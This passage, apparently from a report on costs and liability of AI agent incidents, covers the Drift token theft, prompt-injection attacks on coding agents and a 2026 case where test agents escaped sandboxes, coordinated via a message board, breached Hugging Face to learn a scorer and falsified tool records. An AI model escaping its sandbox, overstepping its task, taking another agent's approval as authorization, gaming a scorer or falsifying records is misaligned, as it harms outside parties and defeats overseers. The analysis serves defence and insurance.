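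This reasoning predicts theft better than destruction, because what an owner loses can be worth little to a thief. An attacker who deleted PocketOS's database would have earned nothing without a ransom. Some attackers also act for political reasons or for fun, so they don't need to profit.

### The tokens behind a chat window

Drift, a product of the sales software company Salesloft, put an AI chatbot on companies' websites. Customers could connect it to other services, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. These connections used OAuth tokens, credentials that let one service act on an account at another without the account's password. Salesloft's systems held these tokens for many customers.

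According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025, downloaded code and added a guest user. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired to investigate, found that the attacker had used Salesloft's personal access tokens for GitHub to look for secrets. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' OAuth tokens.

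*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by Google's threat-intelligence staff, is the main account of what happened next. They report that the attacker used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud. They judge that the attacker's main purpose was to collect credentials. Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were valid, and the attack didn't exploit a flaw in Salesforce.

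The attacker didn't need to deceive the chatbot, so a model that resisted every planted instruction would not have prevented the theft. The case is also limited as evidence about agents, because a simple contact form with the same tokens would have carried much the same risk.

Each customer's losses depended on what it had connected to Drift. The attacker also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues explain that the attacker could reach only accounts specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same company. The software company Elastic found that one of its email accounts had been exposed this way, but its Salesforce records were unaffected.

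Cloudflare (2025), which provides network and security services for websites, lost much more. It used Drift to let website visitors contact it. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August, spent several days working out what the account contained, and on 17 August copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. A tool that takes messages from visitors presumably doesn't need to export every support case. Cloudflare now advises companies to check that outside applications have only the access they need.

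Customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into support requests. When Cloudflare searched the stolen text, it found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity involving them. Still, a connection meant for a chat window had exposed credentials for other systems, a sudden expansion of access of the kind a permission graph is meant to show.

### Possible victims and confirmed victims

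In August, Google told The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. In September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, including Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security services. According to The Record, all three confirmed that someone had stolen information about their customers.

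By November, at least one account, Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), had dropped the word "potentially" and described the business applications of more than 700 organisations as compromised. But an organisation whose token was stolen didn't necessarily lose data. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, found that someone had tried and failed to use a stolen Drift token to access Okta's own Salesforce account.

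At least 22 organisations confirmed an impact, but the true number is probably far higher, because this count leaves out companies that hadn't finished checking or didn't want to announce a loss. Cloudflare writes of hundreds of affected organisations. Neither count measures the cost in money.

### Who did the cleaning up

Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. It also replaced credentials, reduced staff privileges and stopped using personal access tokens for GitHub. Salesforce had disconnected Salesloft's main product as a precaution, although investigators found only limited reconnaissance in that product. Sales teams that used it could keep working, but their records no longer synced between Salesloft and Salesforce.

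Drift's customers had to do much of the work. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected services with API keys had to revoke each key themselves. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen and to search the connected systems for exposed secrets.

Cloudflare assembled staff from its security, IT, product, legal and communications teams. It disconnected all outside services from Salesforce, reconnected them with new credentials, and began replacing those credentials weekly. Cloudflare accepted responsibility for its choice of tools but had to ask its customers to replace any secret they had ever sent to its support staff. Those customers had no say in whether Cloudflare used Drift, so for them the risk was an externality.

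Some companies had to warn customers even though the attacker hadn't entered the companies' own systems. Sophos' *Advisory* (2025) reports that the security company's Salesforce records were unaffected, but that the company had found an "edge case" involving limited support data and 20 customers.

Slow disclosure probably made the clean-up harder. Salesloft announced a security issue on 20 August and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the alert didn't mention stolen tokens. Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was affected, six days after the attacker copied its data. Reconnecting Drift stopped the old tokens from working, but it didn't invalidate the secrets the attacker had already copied.

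Courts may shift some of the cost. *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* (Caulder, October 2025) reported a proposed class action against the two software companies over personal information allegedly exposed that August. Salesforce has asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to dismiss a separate case about security incidents among its customers, and the court scheduled a hearing for 29 October 2026.

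In March 2026, Salesloft, by then operating as Clari + Salesloft, announced that it would phase out Drift and refer its customers to another AI company. The company described this as a product decision and didn't mention the theft, so it's unclear whether the breach contributed.

### Why one stolen token failed

The token that failed at Okta was valid, but Okta's Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses, and the attacker's address wasn't one of them. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this restriction the single most important control in preventing a breach.

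The restriction didn't reduce what Drift could do for Okta. Salesloft said after the theft that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of addresses, so other customers could in principle have applied the same rule. The main drawback was the setup, which Okta describes as a significant effort. Okta had to configure the rule for both people and programs, and it moved all its employees onto a company network with fixed addresses. It adds that many software providers don't offer such a restriction.

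Okta sells identity products and used the incident to promote an industry standard that it supports, but the control it credits here is a feature of Salesforce. An attacker who sent requests through Drift's own servers might still have passed the check. Okta therefore also recommends tying each token cryptographically to the program that requested it, so that a copy doesn't work elsewhere.

Three months after the Drift theft, Okta reported that attackers had compromised another software provider, Gainsight, and that the same controls had again protected Okta. Two cases can't establish a trend, but one would expect profit-seeking attackers to target companies that hold access to many customers' systems, because one break-in there gives them access that would otherwise take hundreds.

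### OpenClaw's optional sandbox

Attackers can reach many systems at once by breaking into a vendor or by finding a weakness in an agent that many people run themselves. OpenClaw is a self-hosted personal agent that spread in early 2026. McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for Sophos, that OpenClaw runs each session's tools in a separate Docker container only if the user turns this on. Otherwise, the tools run on the same machine as the agent's main program.

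According to OpenClaw's documentation, the container is "not a perfect security boundary", though it materially limits which files and programs the agent can reach. OpenClaw makes this protection optional, which is common. McKerchar finds that most harnesses now include some kind of sandbox but that most leave it off by default. Leaving it off is convenient for new users, but when thousands of people keep the same default, an attacker can expect the same broad access on most of their machines.

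Users can also extend OpenClaw with add-ons from a public collection called ClawHub. The add-ons work by giving the model further instructions, so an agent that refused to follow instructions from outside sources couldn't use them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 paper on attacks against agents, compares an agent using an add-on to a web page that loads code from elsewhere. Browsers can usually tell where such code came from and confine it, but agents have no equally reliable way to do either.

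A malicious add-on would also be cheap to spread, because users would install it themselves. In the hypothetical attack above, each attempt cost $10 and narrower permissions made each success worth $200, so the attack was never profitable. If attempts cost nothing, the same attack would become profitable above 5,000 installations. Narrow permissions may therefore not be enough to deter attackers who can distribute add-ons at no cost.

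McKerchar recommends that companies stop agents from installing tools by themselves and have a person review each one. He estimates that a review can take hours, which removes some of the convenience of an agent that can add its own tools.

OpenClaw's default settings and add-ons make it a plausible target, but they aren't evidence of losses. To establish losses, investigators would have to count the hijacked installations and find out what the attackers took.

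### Eleven attacks on agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, three universities and two other organisations, analyses eleven attacks. Most target well-known products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. The paper calls them real-world attacks but names no victims and reports no losses, so they are best counted as demonstrated vulnerabilities.

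The researchers describe the attacks as recent and representative but give no rule for choosing them. Ten of the eleven come from the blog of one security researcher, Rehberger, which is also listed among the authors' affiliations. Four attacks date from 2024 and seven from 2025. The set helps show how access turns a planted instruction into a loss, but it can't show how common each type of attack is.

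For each attack, the researchers identify which established security principles the product broke:

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data can't move to places that shouldn't have it | 11 |
| Least privilege | The agent has only the access its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | A trusted check examines every request | 3 |
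| Tamper resistance | Nobody can use the agent to alter its own controls | 2 |
| Allowance for human error | The design expects people to misjudge prompts and settings | 2 |

These counts are judgements, and the paper isn't entirely consistent about them. For example, its description of an attack on ChatGPT's memory also lists excess privilege as a cause, and including that attack would raise the excess-privilege count to seven.

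A hostile web page got Devin, a coding agent, to publish its entire file system through a tool for putting test websites online. Applying least privilege, by restricting in advance what the tool could publish, would have greatly reduced what the attacker gained.

In an attack on Cursor, a hostile ticket in a project-tracking system led the agent to leak secrets from the developer's code, or cloud credentials from the developer's personal files. Confining Cursor to the project would have protected the personal files but not the secrets in the code. The attack required the developer to have turned off approval prompts, either for the ticket system or more generally, as some developers do to save time.

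Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its makers had mistakenly exempted one. An instruction hidden in a code file could therefore make the agent read secret keys and send them out without asking, even if the developer carefully read every prompt that did appear.

Amp, another coding agent, could edit its own settings file, so an attacker could have it add harmful commands to the list of those that ran without approval. Tamper resistance would have stopped this attack. The researchers recommend preventing the agent from changing the file and requiring a person to approve any changes. This seems to be one of the less disruptive remedies, because most coding tasks don't require an agent to change its own limits.

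### Principles that remain hard to apply

Because an agent's job keeps changing, software that enforces least privilege would have to keep translating the user's request into exact rules. Nobody can yet prove that such rules match what the user meant. A second model could write or check the rules, but it can also make mistakes, and attackers can target it.

Computers also can't always detect when someone breaks a rule that people care about. A company may want to prohibit sharing sensitive data, for example. The operating system can detect only that a program opened a file and later connected to a website. It can block either action, but it can't determine whether the connection carried anything sensitive.

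Secure information flow is supposed to close this gap by labelling data and tracking where it goes, but a language model mixes everything it reads. Suppose an agent reads a confidential salary file and a public travel guide, then writes a message about train times. The message may contain nothing confidential, but the system can't verify this, so it has to give the message the labels of both sources. Once the agent has read enough, its outputs all carry every label, and it can't send anything without an exception. A person can approve exceptions, but frequent requests would bring back approval fatigue.

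The researchers also want to separate instructions from data, so that a model could read outside text without following any instructions in it. But useful work sometimes requires following such instructions, as when an agent reads a guide to using a new service. Even perfect separation wouldn't prevent false information from misleading the agent.

They expect these measures to eliminate a large share of attacks once the remaining problems are solved. The eleven cases are weak evidence for this, because the researchers matched principles to attacks afterwards and didn't test whether the defences would have worked. The perfect score for information flow may also partly reflect the choice of cases, since most of the attacks end with leaked data. Tracking information inside an agent would not have protected Drift's customers, because the attacker used the tokens without going through the chatbot.

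McKerchar proposes a more immediate way to make a hijacked agent less valuable. A separate program holds the credential, accepts only a fixed set of requests from the agent, and returns the results. The agent can still misuse those requests, but it can't reveal the credential because it never receives it. This setup requires someone to define every tool in advance and prevents the agent from exploring a new service by itself. He therefore suggests starting with a company's three to five most sensitive connections. The program that holds the credentials would then need strong protection, because a store of many credentials is what made Drift worth attacking.

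### Why confirmed hijackings are scarce

The confirmed losses here come from stolen credentials, while the eleven attacks that manipulated a model have no named victims. McKerchar likewise observes that the best-known examples of hijacked agents are research demonstrations. Attackers do seem to be trying to hijack agents, though. McKerchar cites a Google study of an archive of public web pages, which found planted instructions ranging from pranks to attempts to steal data. Malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but that figure does not measure how many agents followed them.

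One explanation is that stealing credentials pays better. A stolen token works every time until someone revokes or restricts it, while a planted instruction works only if an agent reads it, obeys it and has access to something valuable. If so, hijackings should become more common as companies give agents more access, unless models become much better at resisting them.

Hijackings may also be happening already but going unreported, like other silent leaks. Cloudflare discovered its loss only because its suppliers told it, and it had to reconstruct the theft from leftover logs because the attacker had deleted the export job. A person whose agent leaked a file may have no supplier to warn them and no logs to check.

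## Incident reports of agents that went on beyond their task

In runaway task persistence, an agent keeps trying after a sensible person would have given up, and each attempt adds to the damage. This can happen without an attacker or a single disastrous command. Developers still want persistent agents, because hard problems often take many failed attempts to solve. In its technical report on an intrusion that its own agents carried out in July 2026, OpenAI says that models that can work for long periods are crucial for complex tasks.

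### When to give up

Suppose a company gives an agent repair jobs that are each worth $50. One job in five is impossible, but nobody knows which ones. An attempt costs $2.50, and on a possible job it succeeds 10% of the time. The first attempt earns $4 on average, which is more than it costs. But every failure makes it more likely that the job is impossible, and after 14 failures the next attempt would earn only about $2.39, which is less than it costs. If the company stops the agent there, it finishes 77% of the possible jobs and wastes at most $35 on an impossible one.

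An agent that doesn't pay the $2.50 saves nothing by stopping, so even a small chance of success makes it worth continuing. Pinter's model of market discipline allows for agents that value the income paying for their computing, but an agent trained only to finish tasks has no reason to save money. It continues until it succeeds or a limit on time, money or access stops it.

The right limit is lower if the attempts also harm other people. If each attempt does an average of $1 of damage to outsiders, the agent should stop after 6 failures instead of 14, and it would finish only 47% of the possible jobs. A company that doesn't pay for the damage has little reason to give up the extra completed jobs.

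### Runaway bills

The most direct cost of an agent that keeps running is the computing bill. StackGen, which sells a platform for software operations, reportedly described a coding assistant that was left running for four days and cost $3,762. That is about $39 an hour on average, and at that rate a $100 limit would have stopped it in less than three hours.

The press has reported much larger sums, but these cover whole companies. Fortune (2026) writes that Uber reportedly used up its 2026 budget for AI coding within four months, three times the planned rate, and that Amazon reportedly spent $500 million on AI in one month. These budgets didn't limit spending, but we can't tell from the figures whether any one agent ran for too long. Employees may just have found more work for agents than their managers expected.

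A better documented bill comes from a deliberate use of agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the July intrusion for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. They used agents to read the records and estimate that this used roughly $400,000 of computing credits in six days, or about $67,000 a day. OpenAI supplied the credits and raised the investigators' limit on how much text they could process per minute tenfold. This allowed three people to run agents that, on average, cost more in two hours than StackGen's coding assistant did in four days.

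A hard budget puts a ceiling on such a bill:

Largest bill = number of agents × (limit per agent + hourly spending × hours until shut-off)

With a $100 limit checked every hour, the coding assistant could have cost at most $139. A thousand such agents could still cost $139,000, so a company also needs a limit on the total. An alert is much weaker than a limit because somebody has to read it. If the alert went out at $100 on a Friday evening and nobody saw it for 60 hours, the bill would reach about $2,450.

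A budget sometimes stops an agent just before it would have finished. It also limits only the agent's spending, not the damage it does. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, and no spending limit would have stopped it.

### An intrusion that began with impossible tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specific flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It relied instead on isolating each agent in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact the others.

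The agents could still install software through an internal package service that could download from the internet. OpenAI explains that its controls balanced security against usefulness, because some work needed outside packages. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet. Their effective authority was wider than the isolation suggested, because it included whatever they could get the service to do.

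Many of the tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. OpenAI had also trained the research prototype behind most of the activity to be highly persistent.

On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help in the package service. Other agents found it and replied, and the service became a message board. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that had used the board by 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They started with user credentials already exposed on the internet, then used flaws in Hugging Face's systems to reach private data and source code and gain administrator-level access.

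OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the attack on Hugging Face. If there were 20,000, about 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused because it had been asked to exploit a test target, not a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. A few agents refused to take part. Approval from another agent in the same position cannot replace the independent authorization that is supposed to limit how much damage an agent can do.

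### What the agents were trying to get

Hugging Face, which saw the attack from outside, concluded that the intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the evaluation, after the agent inferred that the company might host the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents wanted to cheat, but conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer, the program that marks each task, worked. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task. They held back from submitting these flags because they had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended flaw. They thought Hugging Face was a good place to look for details of that check.

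OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check. Agents would have received full marks for submitting their flags, so days of intrusion did not improve their scores. This kind of persistence is particularly harmful because the agents already had what they needed but had not been told so.

The investigators base their account of the motive on about 1,300 transcripts that include the reasoning the models wrote before they acted. These are better evidence than the "confession" at PocketOS, which the agent wrote afterwards, but they still have weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them. Agents had also falsified tool records in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases the investigators found were small tests. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the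 investigators write that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### Budgets that agents could share

OpenAI gave some agents enough computing power to run for days. It found that agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to use the message board. This may be partly because they had more time to find it.

Limiting each agent individually would have been less effective than it sounds, because the agents shared their work. The agent that had started the main board gave its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and that second agent went on to direct hundreds of others. Some experiments might ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so some agents recruited others that had nearly used up their budgets and had little left to lose.

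Muruaga's rule that a sub-agent inherits its parent's used budget would not have prevented this, because OpenAI had started these agents separately and never meant them to interact. A limit on time or money therefore has to cover the whole group if its members can leave anything for one another. Erasing what each run leaves behind also helps, but it may not be enough. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board when it rebuilt the package service in early July, and agents had made a new one by 8 July.

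Outside events ended the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the runs stopped at the same moment, including those of the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some external process ended them, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some of them mistook the loss of access for a temporary fault and decided to wait.

### The decision to let the tests continue

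OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked the package service offline. Responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the service. They repaired what they could and let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed.

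OpenAI partly blames the failure on poor communication, because the people who handled the July outage didn't know what the message board meant. Incentives may also have mattered. Suppose stopping a test costs the developer $50,000 in delay and wasted computing, while an intrusion would cost it $5 million and outsiders another $20 million. The developer gains from stopping only if the chance of an intrusion is above 1%, but if it counted everyone's losses, it would stop at anything above 0.2%. If an alert indicates a 0.5% chance of an intrusion, a developer that considers only its own costs will let the test run.

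OpenAI now requires staff responding to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes interruptions more likely, but agents can no longer continue just because staff are unsure. OpenAI also plans to reward models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping, which its earlier training did not do.

The company already had software that monitors models' reasoning, but didn't run it on these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate comes from running the monitor on a known incident, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms staff would have had to handle.

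### Who paid for the intrusion

Hugging Face had no part in the test but did much of the immediate work of responding to the incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced credentials and brought in outside investigators, with staff working around the clock. The company also advised its users to replace their access tokens. The agents had read five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese news report that draws on NBC News.

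Safeguards on other companies' commercial models made Hugging Face's response harder. It tried to use these models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to an open model on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours. The attacking agents were running with reduced safeguards, so in this case the restrictions slowed Hugging Face more than the agents.

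Hugging Face has not published a total for its losses. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that the company had asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing and the agents' complete records, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. The amount requested may be far from the actual cost. Hugging Face had taken no legal action against OpenAI by the end of September, according to Punto Informatico's *Attacco contro Hugging Face*.

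OpenAI's own costs were probably also large. It rebuilt parts of its research systems, moved staff to security work, and stopped all training and use of the prototype and the models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, for two weeks by its later account, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI describes the cost and delays as significant but gives no figure. The intrusion did not cause all of this, because the company was also preparing for the abilities of a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Some of the spending should also prevent later losses.

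The agents also caused smaller problems for people and companies that had even less to do with the test. JFrog, which makes the package service, had to fix the flaws that the agents had found. The agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. They also used the account of another company's user for storage. These problems are externalities, since OpenAI decided how long the agents could run and none of those affected knew about the test.

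### Harmed parties that learn late

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. If Hugging Face's monitoring had been weaker, it would have depended on OpenAI, whose investigation began with an alert about activity in its own systems, to notice the attack.

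Other victims have waited much longer to learn of an incident. In June 2026, an AI agent reportedly gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, and the government learned of it only on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. Until then, nobody at the agency could respond by replacing a credential, checking its records or warning the people whose information might be involved. The operator of an agent usually has the best record of what it did, but disclosure exposes the operator to embarrassment and possible lawsuits, while mostly benefiting the victim.

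Public incidents may therefore be only a small part of the total. In a civil case against OpenAI, California alleges that the company admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but made only 27 public, SGGP reports. If that is right, about two-thirds of the incidents the company knew about stayed private. StackGen also found that incidents at outside vendors take roughly three times as long to fix, according to the trade publication Channel Dive.

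### How often agents leave their task in tests

Controlled tests avoid this problem because testers also count the runs in which nothing happened. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is 8% of runs, but with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. If the 19 actions had been spread randomly across runs, they would have occurred in about 18 runs instead of 10. An agent that takes one unsanctioned action therefore seems more likely to take another in the same run, although some tasks may simply offer more opportunities.

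AISI also compared two OpenAI models in a simulated environment, with the company's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

The newer model may have completed such attacks at a higher rate because it attempted them more often, was better at carrying them out, or both. Either way, the result supports the earlier suggestion that a better model can do more damage with the same permissions.

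These percentages shouldn't be applied directly to an agent that answers mail or repairs code. Security tests ask a model to break into something, so attacking the wrong target is close to the assigned work. In the Hugging Face case, the agents also had impossible tasks, very large budgets and reduced safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and harness of its public products, the tendency to compromise outside systems fell more than 100-fold in some cases. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than the agents in its tests.

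A low rate can still produce many incidents. If an agent went beyond its task in one of every 10,000 ordinary sessions, a product with a million sessions a day would have 100 such cases. Most would probably do little harm, but that depends on what the agent can access.

Ordinary deployments are also riskier than tests in one respect. OpenAI's agents had to get through several barriers to reach another company's data, but many deployed agents already have access to live databases, customer records and stored credentials. Such an agent may do serious damage if it persists too long, even if it never gets past a barrier.

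## Insurance, contracts and liability law

An insurer that misjudges the risk from an agent loses its own money, so it has a stronger reason than a survey respondent to judge carefully. Its prices and policy terms are therefore useful evidence of what it believes about that risk. The evidence is indirect, because a high price can reflect large expected losses, uncertainty about them, or a lack of competing insurers.

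### Silent coverage and exclusions

Many businesses have some insurance against their agents' mistakes through policies they bought for other purposes. A general liability policy covers injury and property damage that a business causes to others, and a cyber policy covers events such as data breaches. If a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may have to pay when an agent causes such a loss. Insurers call this silent coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that silent coverage made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents in March 2026. The insurers had not priced this risk, and many probably didn't know how much of it they held.

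Underwriters, who decide which risks to insure and at what price, may have been too optimistic about how well their customers manage AI risk. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, thought their customers managed it adequately. In a separate Deloitte survey, only one business in five claimed to have mature controls over autonomous agents. The two figures suggest a gap between underwriters' confidence and businesses' controls, but they can't measure it because "adequate" and "mature" are different standards.

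Insurers have begun to exclude AI from existing policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for much of the US market, released three optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. One of them, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), applies to harm from a company's products and completed work. It removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. According to the National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, the broadest of the three also removes cover for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation.

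ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses such as text or code. Agents fit this definition because they act by producing text and code, but as Trout and colleagues point out, so does a chatbot that only answers one question at a time. The exclusion therefore applies equally to an agent with read-only access and one with an administrator's password, and a company can't avoid it by narrowing an agent's permissions.

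The insurance group W. R. Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for claims attributable to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. The insurer Hamilton Select has a narrower exclusion for professional liability policies, which applies only to the use of generative AI "by the insured". If a supplier's agent causes a loss and the policyholder used no AI itself, Berkley's wording would exclude the claim, but Hamilton Select's might not.

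It isn't clear how many policies now contain such exclusions. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers filed, but approval only permits an insurer to use a form. *The coverage gap* (aicentral) reports that the insurer AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. In an interview reported in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026), Erin Kenneally argued that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. Her company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI, so it would benefit if insurers wanted to cover more of it.

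Courts may also refuse to enforce the broadest exclusions. According to the National Law Review, a definition of AI broad enough to include predictive text could be ambiguous, and courts interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer.

### Policies that name AI

Leading cyber insurers have moved in the opposite direction. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes additions to cyber policies confirming that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure. Many of these additions set a sublimit, which is a lower maximum payout for one type of claim. A company with $5 million of cyber insurance might be able to claim only $500,000 for a loss involving AI.

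Insurers also tend to write cyber policies on the assumption that an intruder caused the loss. No intruder was involved in the PocketOS deletion, which the company's own agent carried out with a valid credential, so it might not have triggered such a policy. These policies therefore seem better suited to compromise than to privilege escalation or runaway persistence.

Autonomy also makes professional liability coverage less certain. The National Law Review gives the example of an AI system that invents a detail in a patient's notes. If a doctor reads the notes and misses the error, this is ordinary malpractice, which the doctor's policy should cover. If the system enters the error straight into a prescription, it is less clear that a professional did anything the policy insures.

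A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla tests a customer's models and reviews how the customer manages risk before offering coverage. Armilla avoids insuring medical diagnosis and mental health applications. Munich Re insures companies that design models and those that use them. Trout and colleagues found standalone policies with limits of up to $50 million, which they consider one or two orders of magnitude too low for the largest deployments. They describe these policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow in coverage.

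An insurer might exclude AI because many claims could arrive together, even if it expected most agents to do little harm. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, one of Trout's co-authors, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He was more worried that a fault in a widely used model would lead to thousands of claims at once.

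### A formula for the premium

Trout and colleagues propose a schematic formula for the premium, the price of a policy:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

- Severity is the average cost of an incident.
- Probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use, such as one task.
- Exposure is how much the customer uses the agent.
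- System specifications raise or lower the price according to the agent's design and safeguards.
- Sector adjusts for the industry, since the same mistake may cost more at a bank than in a shop's stockroom.
- Accumulation loading is an extra charge for the risk that many customers suffer losses from the same cause.

The figures in this example and in the table are invented. Suppose an incident costs $200,000 on average and happens once in every 100,000 tasks, and a company's agent does 50,000 tasks a year. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. With a profit margin of 10% and all other factors set to 1, the insurer divides this by 0.9 and charges $111,111. The table also shows two alternatives, in which the company either adds containment that earns a factor of 0.7 or narrows the agent's access so that an incident costs $20,000.

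| | Broad access | Broad access with containment discount | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per incident | $200,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| System specifications factor | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Adjusted expected loss per year | $100,000 | $70,000 | $10,000 |
| Premium | $111,111 | $77,778 | $11,111 |

Narrow access saves the company $100,000 a year in premiums. If the restrictions take up 1,000 hours of staff time a year, at $60 an hour, the company still gains a net $40,000. At 2,000 hours, it loses $20,000 and should look for a less disruptive way to limit access.

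An insurance premium encourages a company to limit its agent's access only if the insurer adjusts the premium for that access. A company that pays $111,111 regardless of what its agent can reach doesn't lower its premium by narrowing the permissions on an access token. Insurance then creates moral hazard, because the company has less reason to prevent losses that the insurer covers. Policies can reduce this problem by making the customer pay part of each loss.

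Trout and colleagues report no actual discount for containing an agent. As precedents, they cite cyber insurance discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance based on engineers' safety reports. A 30% discount for containment would be within that range. The tenfold reduction from narrower access is much larger, and an insurer would offer it only if it trusted the limits to hold. The insurer would also have to avoid counting the same limits twice. If it lowered the assumed severity to $20,000 and also applied the 0.7 factor for the same restriction, it would charge $7,778, less than the expected loss of $10,000.

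### Too little data about a moving target

Public records of AI incidents rarely include costs, so insurers have to estimate severity from their own claims and from similar losses that didn't involve AI. Probability is harder to estimate. Suppose an insurer covers 20 companies like the one with broad access and records ten incidents in a year. That matches the assumed rate, but with so few incidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly twice that. The right premium could therefore range from about $53,000 to $204,000.

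By the time the insurer has more data, the agents will have changed. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the length of task an agent can complete by itself doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the length would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. A customer might also double its use of the agent, which would double the expected loss unless the incident rate fell.

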